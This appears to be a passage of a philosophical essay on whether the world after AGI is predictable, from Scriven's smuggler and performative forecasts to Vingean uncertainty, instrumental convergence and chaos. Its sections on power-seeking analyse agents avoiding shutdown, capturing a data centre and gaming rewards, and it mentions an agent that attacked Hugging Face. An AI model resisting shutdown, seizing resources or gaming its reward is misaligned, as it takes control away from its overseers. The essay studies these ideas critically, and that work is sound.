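MacIntyre still thought parts of human life were predictable. People coordinate their actions through timetables and routines, catch more colds in winter, and can rely on the laws of nature, and their social class affects what education they get. He thought people want their surroundings to be predictable enough to plan in, but want their own actions to be unpredictable enough that others can't control them. In *Explaining the Unpredictable*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes adds that societies organise many of their main institutions to deal with the instability that conflict causes. If people could predict the conflicts, they would need the institutions much less.

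All four of MacIntyre's reasons why human affairs are unpredictable applied long before computers, and they would also apply to a world of AGIs. Machines that invent concepts quickly and negotiate with one another by the million would strengthen at least the first three. Judged by these reasons alone, AGI again looks like more of the same. But of MacIntyre's sources of predictability, only the laws of nature would be sure to remain. Vinge's worry about the loss of old models applies to the others.

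### The agent who defies the prediction

Popper and MacIntyre left open whether a forecaster who knew enough could predict one person's choice. The philosopher Michael Scriven tried to prove in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that in some cases no amount of knowledge would make this possible.

Suppose that a smuggler has to land tonight at either the north or the south harbour, and a customs officer wants to predict which. Scriven's proof assumes that the smuggler chooses rationally, that he cares more about proving the prediction wrong than about which harbour he uses, and that he knows everything the officer knows, with enough time and computing power to work out what follows from it before he chooses. Now suppose that the officer's information implies that the smuggler will go north. The smuggler works out the same prediction from the same information and goes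 south. The prediction is false, so either some of the information is false or it never implied a prediction.

The officer can't escape by reversing her prediction, because the smuggler will work out the reversal too. Keeping her prediction secret doesn't help either, since he can work it out without hearing it. If he tossed a coin, she would still be right half the time by luck, but if he can duplicate her reasoning, she is never right. Scriven calculated that with *n* harbours, duplicating her reasoning beats choosing at random by *u*/*n*, where *u* is how much the smuggler values surprise, so the advantage is smaller when there are many harbours.

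Scriven thought such a choice had causes, and that an investigator might later explain exactly why the smuggler went south. He also accepted that the officer can make vaguer predictions, such as that the smuggler will land somewhere tonight, or that he will avoid a particular harbour out of twenty. Scriven saw nothing specially human about the case. A programmer could easily program a computer to defy predictions in the same way, so such an agent would have been possible in 1965.

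In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out a gap in the proof. The officer's failure to predict the smuggler matters only if she could do enough calculation to reach a prediction. If she simply ran out of time, somebody with a better computer might have predicted him. So Scriven has to assume that the officer and the smuggler both have enough computing power at once. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

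The premise could be false, because the officer and the smuggler each have to work out what the other will do, including all the other's calculations. Suppose their computers are equally fast, and each needs one more hour of computing time than the other has. If the officer has ten hours and the smuggler has five, only she finishes, and she predicts him correctly. If the times are reversed, he escapes. They can't both have an hour more than the other, so they can't both finish, and Scriven's situation never arises. For any smuggler, some officer could predict him. For any officer, some smuggler could evade her, but this is much weaker than saying that one smuggler could evade every possible officer.

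Scriven might let the smuggler calculate for as long as he likes. But the officer may then do the same, and if the Compatibility Premise is false, neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson denied that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle. Their objection seems right, and it makes Scriven's case less useful to Szabo. On their account, whether one agent can predict another depends on how much each can calculate. Two governments with similar computers might each sometimes predict the other. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid human predictions would nearly always succeed, and it could predict people who tried to avoid its predictions. This would be a large change from a world in which everyone's brain is about equally good, although it would matter much less if the superintelligence did not want to surprise us.

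### Forecasts that survive publication

Scriven's smuggler works out the prediction himself, but people more often react to a forecast that someone else has published. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) cites the biblical story of Jonah, who predicted that the city of Nineveh would be destroyed. Its inhabitants repented, and the city survived.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such cases that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made the same point about election forecasts that year.

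Suppose that drivers enter a town either by a bridge or by a tunnel. Each morning the radio announces a forecast *p* of the share who will take the bridge. The drivers dislike queues, so a higher forecast sends more of them to the tunnel, and the share who actually take the bridge is

R(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

If the radio announces 0.8, only 0.4 of the drivers take the bridge. If it announces 0.4 the next day, 0.6 take it. Each forecast changes what the drivers do, as in Morgenstern's problem, but one forecast still comes true. The forecaster needs *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.8 and *p* is about 0.533. When the radio announces 0.533, the drivers react to it, and 0.533 of them take the bridge. In this example the forecaster could find the number by trial and error. If she announces each day the share that took the bridge the day before, she gets 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, and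 each error is half the size of the last.

A forecast that causes its own fulfilment in this way is a fixed point of R. One always exists if the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At a forecast of 0, the gap R(*p*) − *p* can't be negative, because the outcome can't be below 0. At a forecast of 1, it can't be positive, because the outcome can't be above 1. In the example, it falls from 0.8 to −0.7. Because the gap changes continuously, it must be zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must touch the diagonal unless you lift the pencil. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

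Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social forecasting is making accurate private predictions, which are never published. If a forecaster can work out what would happen without publication, and how people would react to the forecast, publishing it adds no further obstacle. Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one version that would come true.

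But a fixed point may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, which includes knowing how far the public will believe her. He also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The drivers are hermits. In his model, where people correct their expectations after each mistake, a public forecast about hermits can be correct even if the forecaster doesn't know how far they believe it, as long as a correct private forecast is possible. Bank depositors are trackers, because each will withdraw her money if she expects the others to. If they believe a forecast of a bank run, it can come true even if nobody could have predicted the run privately.

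Simon's result assumes that people's reactions to a forecast are continuous. Scriven attacked it with an election in which some voters abandon a candidate as soon as the forecast has him winning. Suppose he would get 53 per cent of the vote, but 6 per cent of voters desert him whenever the forecast puts him above 50. Any forecast above 50 then produces a result of 47, and any other forecast produces 53, so no forecast is correct. A jump at exactly 50 per cent is plausible because winning and losing are very different to voters. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the sociologist Richard Henshel and others think continuous reactions are so rare in social life that Simon's theorem hardly ever applies. Market forecasts have another problem. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically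 correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the election above, she could toss a coin and announce either 50 per cent or slightly more than 50. Over many elections the candidate would get 53 per cent half the time and 47 per cent the other half, so the average result would match the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however abruptly people react. He also proves that such forecasts can be useless, because they may explain none of the variation in the results. For example, the coin-tossing forecaster always announces about 50 per cent, and is wrong by about three points each time.

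His method also requires data from repeated cases. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many observations, and people must keep reacting in the same way while the forecaster collects them. Unlike elections and rush hours, the arrival of AGI may happen only once, and some of the reactions would come from minds that nobody has observed before.

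A forecaster may have reasons not to announce the fixed point even if she knows it. Suppose the chance of a water shortage next month is 0.8 − 0.5*p* after the authorities publish a probability of *p*, since people save more water when the published risk is higher. The honest forecast is again 0.533, and its average Brier score is 0.4978. If the forecaster announces 0.525 instead, the true chance rises to 0.5375, and her average score improves slightly to 0.4975. Her forecast is less accurate, but it has made the shortage slightly easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that under fairly mild assumptions the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point. The difference in this example is tiny, but a forecaster with more influence over events could gain more by steering them.

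These results show that a forecaster has to learn how the public reacts to forecasts, and that she learns this from experience. They don't support Morgenstern's claim that social forecasting is impossible. Szabo's comparison therefore requires that people have always reacted to forecasts, and also that either they react in regular ways after AGI or their past reactions were as irregular as the new ones would be.

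### What markets and weather still have

A commenter on Szabo's post made a similar objection to his examples. Nobody can say what the stock market will do tomorrow, but over the long run it rises by some average percentage a year, and analysts know that extreme days come more often than a bell curve would suggest. People who argue about global warming disagree over a range of perhaps five degrees, and all of them rule out a rise of a million. In both cases our models do far better than total ignorance. But the commenter argued that we wouldn't know whether there would be any humans after a singularity, whether economic growth would shoot up, whether one agent would control everything, or whether life would go on as before with better phones. He thought the best anyone could do was to spread probability evenly over the possibilities.

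The first half of this reply is convincing. Markets and weather mostly can't be predicted in detail, though rough predictions are possible. People have lived with this for centuries because the range of outcomes stays roughly the same, but a singularity could change that range.

History contains cases where the range changed. An English landlord in 1750 who had studied five centuries of wages would have seen them rise after the Black Death, when workers were scarce, and fall as the population recovered. He could reasonably have predicted that another large rise in population would make workers poorer again. But in the nineteenth century population and wages rose together. This supports Szabo, because it shows that a great change can end a stable statistical pattern without AI. It offers little reassurance, however, because people compare transformative AI to events like the Industrial Revolution,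 which people at the time foresaw poorly. They also had decades to collect new figures.

The commenter's conclusion that only an even guess remains is much less convincing, because an even guess needs an agreed list of possibilities, and no such list exists for the world after AGI. Without the old statistics, we would also still have knowledge that doesn't depend on them, such as the conservation of energy. He suggested that people who wanted to do better than an even guess should intervene to make their preferred prediction come true.

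### Change per year and change per thought

Another reader thought that the future was becoming baffling sooner than it used to. Someone moved from 1600 to 1650 would have been less surprised than someone moved from 1960 to 2010. If a singularity only continued this trend, people would eventually be able to predict only months or minutes ahead. Martín Soto, who writes about AI, has asked why that should worry anyone.

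Soto begins by comparing a rock with a block of computer chips. Just as much physics goes on in the rock, but its tiny motions hardly affect what you can see, so you can predict that it will stay where it is without tracking them. Engineers design a chip so that its tiny steps do affect the result, so you have to repeat or approximate the computation to predict it. As more of the matter on Earth is used for computing, the Earth becomes harder to predict. Perhaps we can now predict some of its broad features two months ahead, and later we could barely predict them a minute ahead.

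But two months and a minute are measures of clock time, and Soto thinks we should measure how much change we can foresee. He measures change by how much thinking all people and machines do, counted in elementary computing operations. A forecaster who could see a certain number of operations ahead before the singularity may be able to see just as many ahead afterwards, though they will happen faster. If she was content to plan with such limited foresight before, it is hard to see why she should be alarmed now.

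Suppose an analyst can foresee ten years of change at the world's current pace. If everything becomes a hundred times faster, she can foresee only about five weeks ahead. But if she also thinks a hundred times faster, she can think about each change as much as before, and the shorter horizon may not bother her.

Soto's exception is a person who doesn't speed up. An ordinary human analyst would have five weeks to do ten years' worth of thinking. Even if she could run as software and think faster, the world would also be building many more thinking machines, so her share of all the thinking would probably fall. Soto adds that she might struggle even if her share stayed the same. A world with ten times as much thinking may have so many new connections between its parts that predicting it takes more than ten times the effort, although he doubts this based on past evidence. The rules of thumb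 that worked for her in the old world might also fail in the new one.

The exception is more important than the rule because it describes nearly everyone now alive. Lewis and Richardson reached a similar result for the smuggler and the officer, whose success depended on how much each could calculate compared with the other. People might keep up with better tools, but they would then rely on forecasts they couldn't check themselves.

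Soto's measure also leaves out commitments tied to calendar time. A child takes about eighteen years to grow up, and a worker may pay into a pension for forty. Parents who can see only five weeks ahead don't know what world they are preparing their child for, and thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't help them much. Change per thought is the right measure for a trader who can revise her plans at any time, but the number of years also matters for anyone who has to make a promise now and keep it decades later.

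### Whether "unpredictable" was the right test

Szabo's comparison shows that the definition he attacked is too broad. If a singularity is any point beyond which we can't predict events in detail, history is full of them, and calling AGI one tells us nothing new. Popper and MacIntyre explain why human affairs have always been unpredictable in this way, and neither assumes that anything smarter than a human being is involved.

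AGI might still be a singularity in some other sense. A farmer can't predict the weather on a particular day next summer, but she knows roughly how hot and how wet it might get, and she can usually bring in the harvest when she sees a storm coming. Her position would be quite different if the climate changed every week. Since the weather is unpredictable in both situations, unpredictability is the wrong test of whether AGI differs in kind from earlier upheavals. We would have to ask instead which of the regularities people rely on would survive AGI, and whether the people affected could learn new ones fast enough to act on them.

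Szabo could still be right on this better test. If machines take over mental work over several decades, as he expected, people will have time to gather new statistics and change their institutions, and AGI will resemble the spread of literacy. But if most of the change comes within a few years and humans don't speed up with it, the stock market will have been a poor comparison.

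## The view that outcomes can be foreseen when actions cannot

Very capable agents usually achieve their goals, and this might remain true after AGI even if the old statistics about pensions, prices and elections no longer hold. If so, a forecaster who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict the outcome without predicting any of the steps. This idea is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge, although it is mainly a reply to him.

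### The engine and the random player

Chess federations rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the figure to 0.76, and a lead of 800 points to 0.99. The best chess programs are more than 800 points stronger than an ordinary club player, so a spectator at such a game can name the winner with hardly any risk, even if she has no idea what the program will play next.

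A player facing a stronger program can't always name its next move, because if she could, she would play as well as the program. Yampolskiy's proof rests on the same reasoning. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a program improves, we become surer that it will win but less sure how.

It is odd that a spectator can foresee a program's win but not its moves, because the result of a game follows from its moves. Suppose that at every turn she writes down a probability for each move the program might make, and a second player picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both players, yet she should expect the program to win and the random player to lose. Say she always gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that look like losing blunders. If she is right about those moves, the random player has only a 13 per cent chance of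 avoiding them for forty turns. If the program makes such a move, she will suspect that she has misjudged the position, because the program chose the move after finding it good.

So the spectator knows something about the game that her move-by-move forecasts don't include. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence about consequences she hasn't worked out.

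### From the chessboard to the world

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will achieve whatever outcome it is pursuing.

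If "smarter" just means better at steering outcomes toward a goal, this view is close to true by definition. Whether it applies to an AI acting in the world depends on whether the AI's situation is enough like a chess program's. Chess meets four conditions that the world may not.

Skill makes the outcome easier to predict only if the forecaster is right about the goal. The spectator knows the goal from the rules. In a variant called losing chess, the aim is to get rid of all your pieces. Someone who watched a strong program play this variant, and thought it was ordinary chess, would expect it to win material and would see it give away its queen. The stronger the program, the more reliably her predictions would be wrong.

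The program also pursues its goal in every position. A translation program may contain much knowledge without steering the world towards any particular outcome, so a forecaster cannot predict an outcome from its ability.

Skill decides most games of chess, but greater intelligence doesn't improve anyone's odds at a fair roulette wheel. A superintelligence might likewise be unable to make it rain in Madrid on a particular day next spring. If it wanted the rain only to get a good harvest, it could irrigate the fields instead. Luck therefore probably spoils predictions about narrow goals more than predictions about broad ones.

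Finally, a spectator can predict that the program will beat the club player because it is much stronger. Before either of Garry Kasparov's matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue, a spectator could not have been nearly so confident of the winner. Kasparov, then world champion, won 4–2 in 1996 and lost 3½–2½ in 1997. Similarly, if several superintelligences with conflicting goals were about equally capable, a forecaster could know all their goals and still not know whose would prevail. She might predict that they would strike a bargain, but she would need more than Vingean uncertainty to do so.

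### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom tried to use this sort of reasoning to make a forecast. People will create the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, so they should be able to influence its values. The superintelligence could then use its advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. One could therefore argue, he wrote, that predicting the world after the singularity only requires working out what the superintelligence's creators will value.

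Bostrom thought the list of candidates might be fairly short. It would contain the values that many of the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrived. Each value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. According to his track hypothesis, the world would settle onto one of a few tracks and keep moving along it until it reached the attractor at the end. (This assumes that the values last, which is a separate question.)

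He cautioned that knowing a value doesn't tell us what would maximise it, so much of the detail remains unpredictable. Someone might be certain that the future will contain as much pleasure as possible and still not know whether to expect billions of happy people, vats of brain tissue, or something nobody has thought of.

The weaker part of the hypothesis is its assumption of a short list of possible outcomes. Influential people hold mixtures of values, and they make compromises. If the creators had five values between them and weighted them in steps of ten per cent, there would be 1,001 possible compromises. Many of the resulting worlds might look alike, but there is no obvious reason to expect only a handful of distinct ones.

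Bostrom also set aside the possibility that the superintelligence would end up with values nobody intended, which he thought would take a serious mistake. But in his 2014 book he described existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. If such mistakes are normal, nobody can write a complete list of tracks, because it would have to include every value that a system might acquire by accident.

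One of his 1998 predictions did not depend on the list. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. With enough predictions like this one, a forecaster may not need to know the superintelligence's goal.

### What a system with an unknown goal would do

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, proposed that these include staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring resources and better technology. A robot can't fetch coffee or prove theorems if someone has switched it off, so a robot with either as its only goal would have a reason to stay on. Many later writers group most of these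 means under the term "power".

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims: that power would be useful to an agent, and that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting what an agent will do requires the second claim. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that defenders of even the first claim must explain what it means for something to "promote" a goal.

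*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a result of this kind. In a simplified case, a robot can end up in any one of eleven states, including being shut down, and stay there for good. Each state carries a different reward, and the robot heads for the highest. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in one shuffling out of eleven. In the other ten out of eleven, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown, whatever the rewards are for.

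Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, and one that can choose among nine can expect 0.9. They show more generally that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then among the ways of shuffling rewards between states that favour one action over the other, at least half favour the action with more options.

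The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts perfectly. The options also have to match up in the required way. The result about shutdown further assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run, so a quick reward before being switched off doesn't affect its choice. "Most" goals means most shufflings, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so the shufflings are not equally likely in practice. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

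*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the assumption that a system acts perfectly. It gets similar results for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting could redirect the system from one outcome to another. This covers a much wider range of systems, including clumsy ones, but the result is still a count of settings and doesn't predict which one a real system will have.

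### More options, or more power?

Gallow tested the thesis by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Unlike the robot above, Sia may care how she reaches an outcome as well as what the outcome is. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop to take anyone's atoms.

For a single choice between two acts, he proved that her random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, she leans somewhat towards those that leave less to chance. When one choice leads to others, two more biases appear. Suppose that Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of nine later prizes. Today's prize has only one chance in ten of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. She will also often prefer to keep her present desires, for a similar reason. If she changes them, her new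 self will pick an outcome for her, whereas if she keeps them she can pick whichever she likes best. (Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that rationality requires this, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.)

Sia's preference for waiting is much the same effect that Turner and colleagues found, and the two sides disagree more about the conclusions than about the mathematics. Gallow denies that having more choices later amounts to survival or power in any ordinary sense. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but lets her choose again if she lives. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random, she will probably pull it.

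Plans for seizing power would give Gallow's hypothetical agent more choices later, but they are also less predictable, so two of her biases conflict. In an online discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a commenter that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the decision they were discussing.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles with known odds. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that allows everything another does and something more. If the position widens the range in every direction, as a large supply of money, energy or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run some risk to reach it. For example, an agent might be able to achieve 60 per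 cent of what it wants now, or 90 per cent if it first captures a data centre, but nothing if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below one in three.

Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing. But in most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that in many of these cases no measure of power can rank the options unless we know something about the agent's goals. Gallow's roulette game is one such case, since one option offers safety and the other offers more choices. Tarsney argues that convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about nearly anything would give up very little by taking that power.

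### How much the counting proves

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against counting goals. Suppose the designers of the earlier robot, which had ten states to choose from besides shutdown, replace the shutdown state with ninety states inside a room that the robot can enter but never leave. There, all it can do is count sheep, a different number in each state. The best of the hundred states is inside the room in ninety shufflings out of a hundred, so by the same reasoning most robots would enter the room and stay there.

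Thorstad calls the room Dreamland. If the forecast about it is right, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous robots harmless. I think the forecast is plainly wrong, because any sensible robot would see that the ninety states are much alike. The number of states is therefore no guide to what a robot will do, and the argument about shutdown fails as well. This is a familiar problem with treating possibilities as equally likely, since their probabilities then depend on how one lists them.

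Thorstad adds that what an agent would do with shuffled values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. The number of crimes available doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values weren't chosen at random.

This seriously weakens counting arguments, but it weakens Tarsney's strongest result much less. If a position really is better whatever an agent's preferences, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises its expected utility will choose it, so there is no need to count how many would. The question is how often real agents face such a choice, and how much harm they would do to others to get that position. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor,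 since they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad similarly says that he would have plenty of uses for the money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

The view still supports a modest prediction that a system with goals in the world will tend to take resources it is short of when it loses little by doing so. We can't predict whether it would harm people to get them without knowing its other goals.

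### Whether anyone knows the goals of present systems

Chess meets four conditions. The one most in doubt for AI as companies now build it is that the forecaster knows the goal.

Goal-directedness is also in doubt, but less so each year. As Tarsney notes, a language model isn't very agentic on its own, but developers can put it inside a larger program that takes an instruction, makes a plan and carries it out. They have strong commercial reasons to do this well. The resulting system may still not maximise anything as single-mindedly as a chess program does. Whether skill decides the outcome and whether the system has equal rivals depend less on how it is built than on the question being asked and the state of the industry.

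Engineers give a system goals by training it, and they can't easily inspect what it has learned. Thorstad describes two ways this can go wrong. The reward may be a poor match for what the designers want, as when a simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Or the reward may be fine but the agent learns the wrong lesson from it. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A forecaster who relied on the designers' intentions would have been wrong both times. The power theorems have the same weakness when applied to trained systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends their prediction to learned behaviour only "insofar as" that behaviour optimises the reward used in training.

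Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models, because they understand instructions far better than those simple agents did. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad way of reaching a goal. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a hard task, since the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

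Still, being uncertain about the goal is very different from the total ignorance that Gallow's random desires represent. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight can usually predict that it will book one without knowing which websites it will visit, and the company that trained the agent knows much more about its habits. A forecaster can put odds on the goals that a future system might have. Suppose she gives 80 per cent to the goal its builders intended and 20 per cent to something else. Making the system more capable would let her predict the outcome in each case more definitely, but it would not change those odds.

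## The view that economics and physics still apply after AGI

A forecaster who doesn't know what a superintelligence wants may still know some of its limits and the tradeoffs it would face. No signal travels faster than light, and a computer that is busy with one task isn't available for another. People who make this argument expect the future after AGI to be harder to predict than the near future is now, but they don't expect prediction to become impossible at a particular point. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

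On this view, broad features of the world after AGI are easier to predict than details, much as a mountain is visible through fog when a tree is not, and careful study improves the predictions. If Vinge's "opaque wall" were real, every question about that world would be equally hopeless, and studying them would be a waste of time.

### What economics can say about unfamiliar minds

Vinge's best argument was that our models of society depend on humans running it. Hanson replies that much of economics doesn't depend on that. If two AI systems needed the same electricity, its price would still rise, and the less wasteful system would still tend to outlast the other. This reasoning requires scarcity and competition, but hardly any psychology. Bostrom agreed that economic rationality would make some posthuman behaviour predictable, but only in a world with several independent agents, and he suspected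 there might be just one.

Hanson used economics mainly to challenge Vinge's timetable. Vinge expected smarter minds to make faster progress, but Hanson replied that economists had found no simple link between how fast an economy grows and how clever or quick its workers are. If calculation makes up a tenth of all costs and better computers halve its price, output rises once by about 5 per cent, and then growth returns to its old rate. Improvements also get harder as people use up the easy ones. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design. In the mailing-list discussion between Finney and colleagues, Hanson added that even if computers came to dominate the world's thinking and kept improving at the rate of the 1990s, total computing power would double only about every two years. He wasn't sure that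 this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cleverness alone makes growth explode. It is weaker against Good's feedback loop, because a machine that does research can cut costs again and again. Hanson also allowed for an exception, writing that growth might spurt if biology no longer limited how fast human-like workers could reproduce. He later wrote a book about that exception.

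### More's Surge

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, had no doubt people would eventually build AI as capable as themselves. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, because human-level minds had long studied intelligence without producing anything smarter. He doubted even more that its arrival would change everything within weeks, because a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation and would have to wait for the results of its experiments. More expected a "Surge", in which progress speeds up impressively but without a discontinuity.

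Suppose that developing a new battery takes 1,000 days, 600 for thinking and 400 for tests, construction and permits. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in less than a day, but the other work would still take 400 days. The whole project would go about two and a half times as fast, which is a surge by More's standards, not a singularity.

More cited computers as a precedent. Businesses had used them for decades before productivity clearly improved, because managers first had to reorganise the work. Finney thought AI might make this problem much worse, with laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and some people pushing ahead while others hung back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

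Vinge didn't expect old investments to slow the transition much, because he thought new technology would be so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had spent enormous sums on the old kind. He also expected superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure soon and not to depend much on the people left behind. This second reply is more serious, because most of More's delays come from working with human organisations. A system with its own laboratories and factories could avoid many of them, though it would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. But it would need to acquire the laboratories first, so More's limits are strongest at the beginning of the transition and may give people some time to react.

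### Futures that physics and mathematics exclude

In 1998, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean that we would have to give every possible future the same probability, and he found this ridiculous. At the very least, we can exclude futures that break the laws of physics.

If relativity is right, a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2050 can't send back a picture before 2058, whoever builds it. Computer science also sets limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out a circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. A description that fits on a few pages can specify a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method solves every case on an ordinary computer, so a superintelligence couldn't find one.

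Nielsen argued against what he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", that prediction is pointless because future technology will achieve anything the laws of physics allow. Even if it will, he replied, people don't yet know what those laws allow. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only theory available since the 1920s. Existing theories may imply other limits that people haven't yet discovered. Vinge had suggested that any goal would be attainable after the singularity if a human could state it and anyone could objectively measure its success, but he accepted that Nielsen had given good counterexamples.

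Predictions of this kind are about as safe as any about the far future, but they leave a great deal open. Relativity would still hold whether everyone became rich or everyone died. Nielsen conceded that these constraints were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions.

### Twelve bounces

Chaos limits prediction more directly, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially and soon make a forecast useless, even if the forecaster knows the rules perfectly. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) worked out how soon this happens in a simplified game of pinball.

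A ball bounces without friction between three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and at least 5 centimetres separate any two. Suppose a predictor has the ball's sideways position wrong by a tiny distance of *e* centimetres as it approaches the first disk.

1. The disk is curved, so the ball strikes it at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *e*/2 radians, the error divided by the radius.
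2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives. The bounce therefore doubles the error, and the ball's new direction is wrong by at least *e* radians.
3. The ball then travels at least 5 centimetres to the next disk, and over that distance the error in direction becomes an error in position of at least 5*e*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. At a factor of five, an error of a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom, grows to 12.5 nanometres after three bounces, a fifth of a millimetre after nine, and 2.4 centimetres after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the predictor can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

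More intelligence doesn't help, because the calculation isn't what makes prediction difficult. Better instruments don't help much either. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces, and measurements a million times more precise add only about nine more.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best achievable precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which knowing a position more exactly means knowing the velocity less exactly. He seems to overstate the principle's effect. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would let someone predict about twenty bounces. On a real table, though, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the prediction sooner, and even a limit of twenty bounces would support his point.

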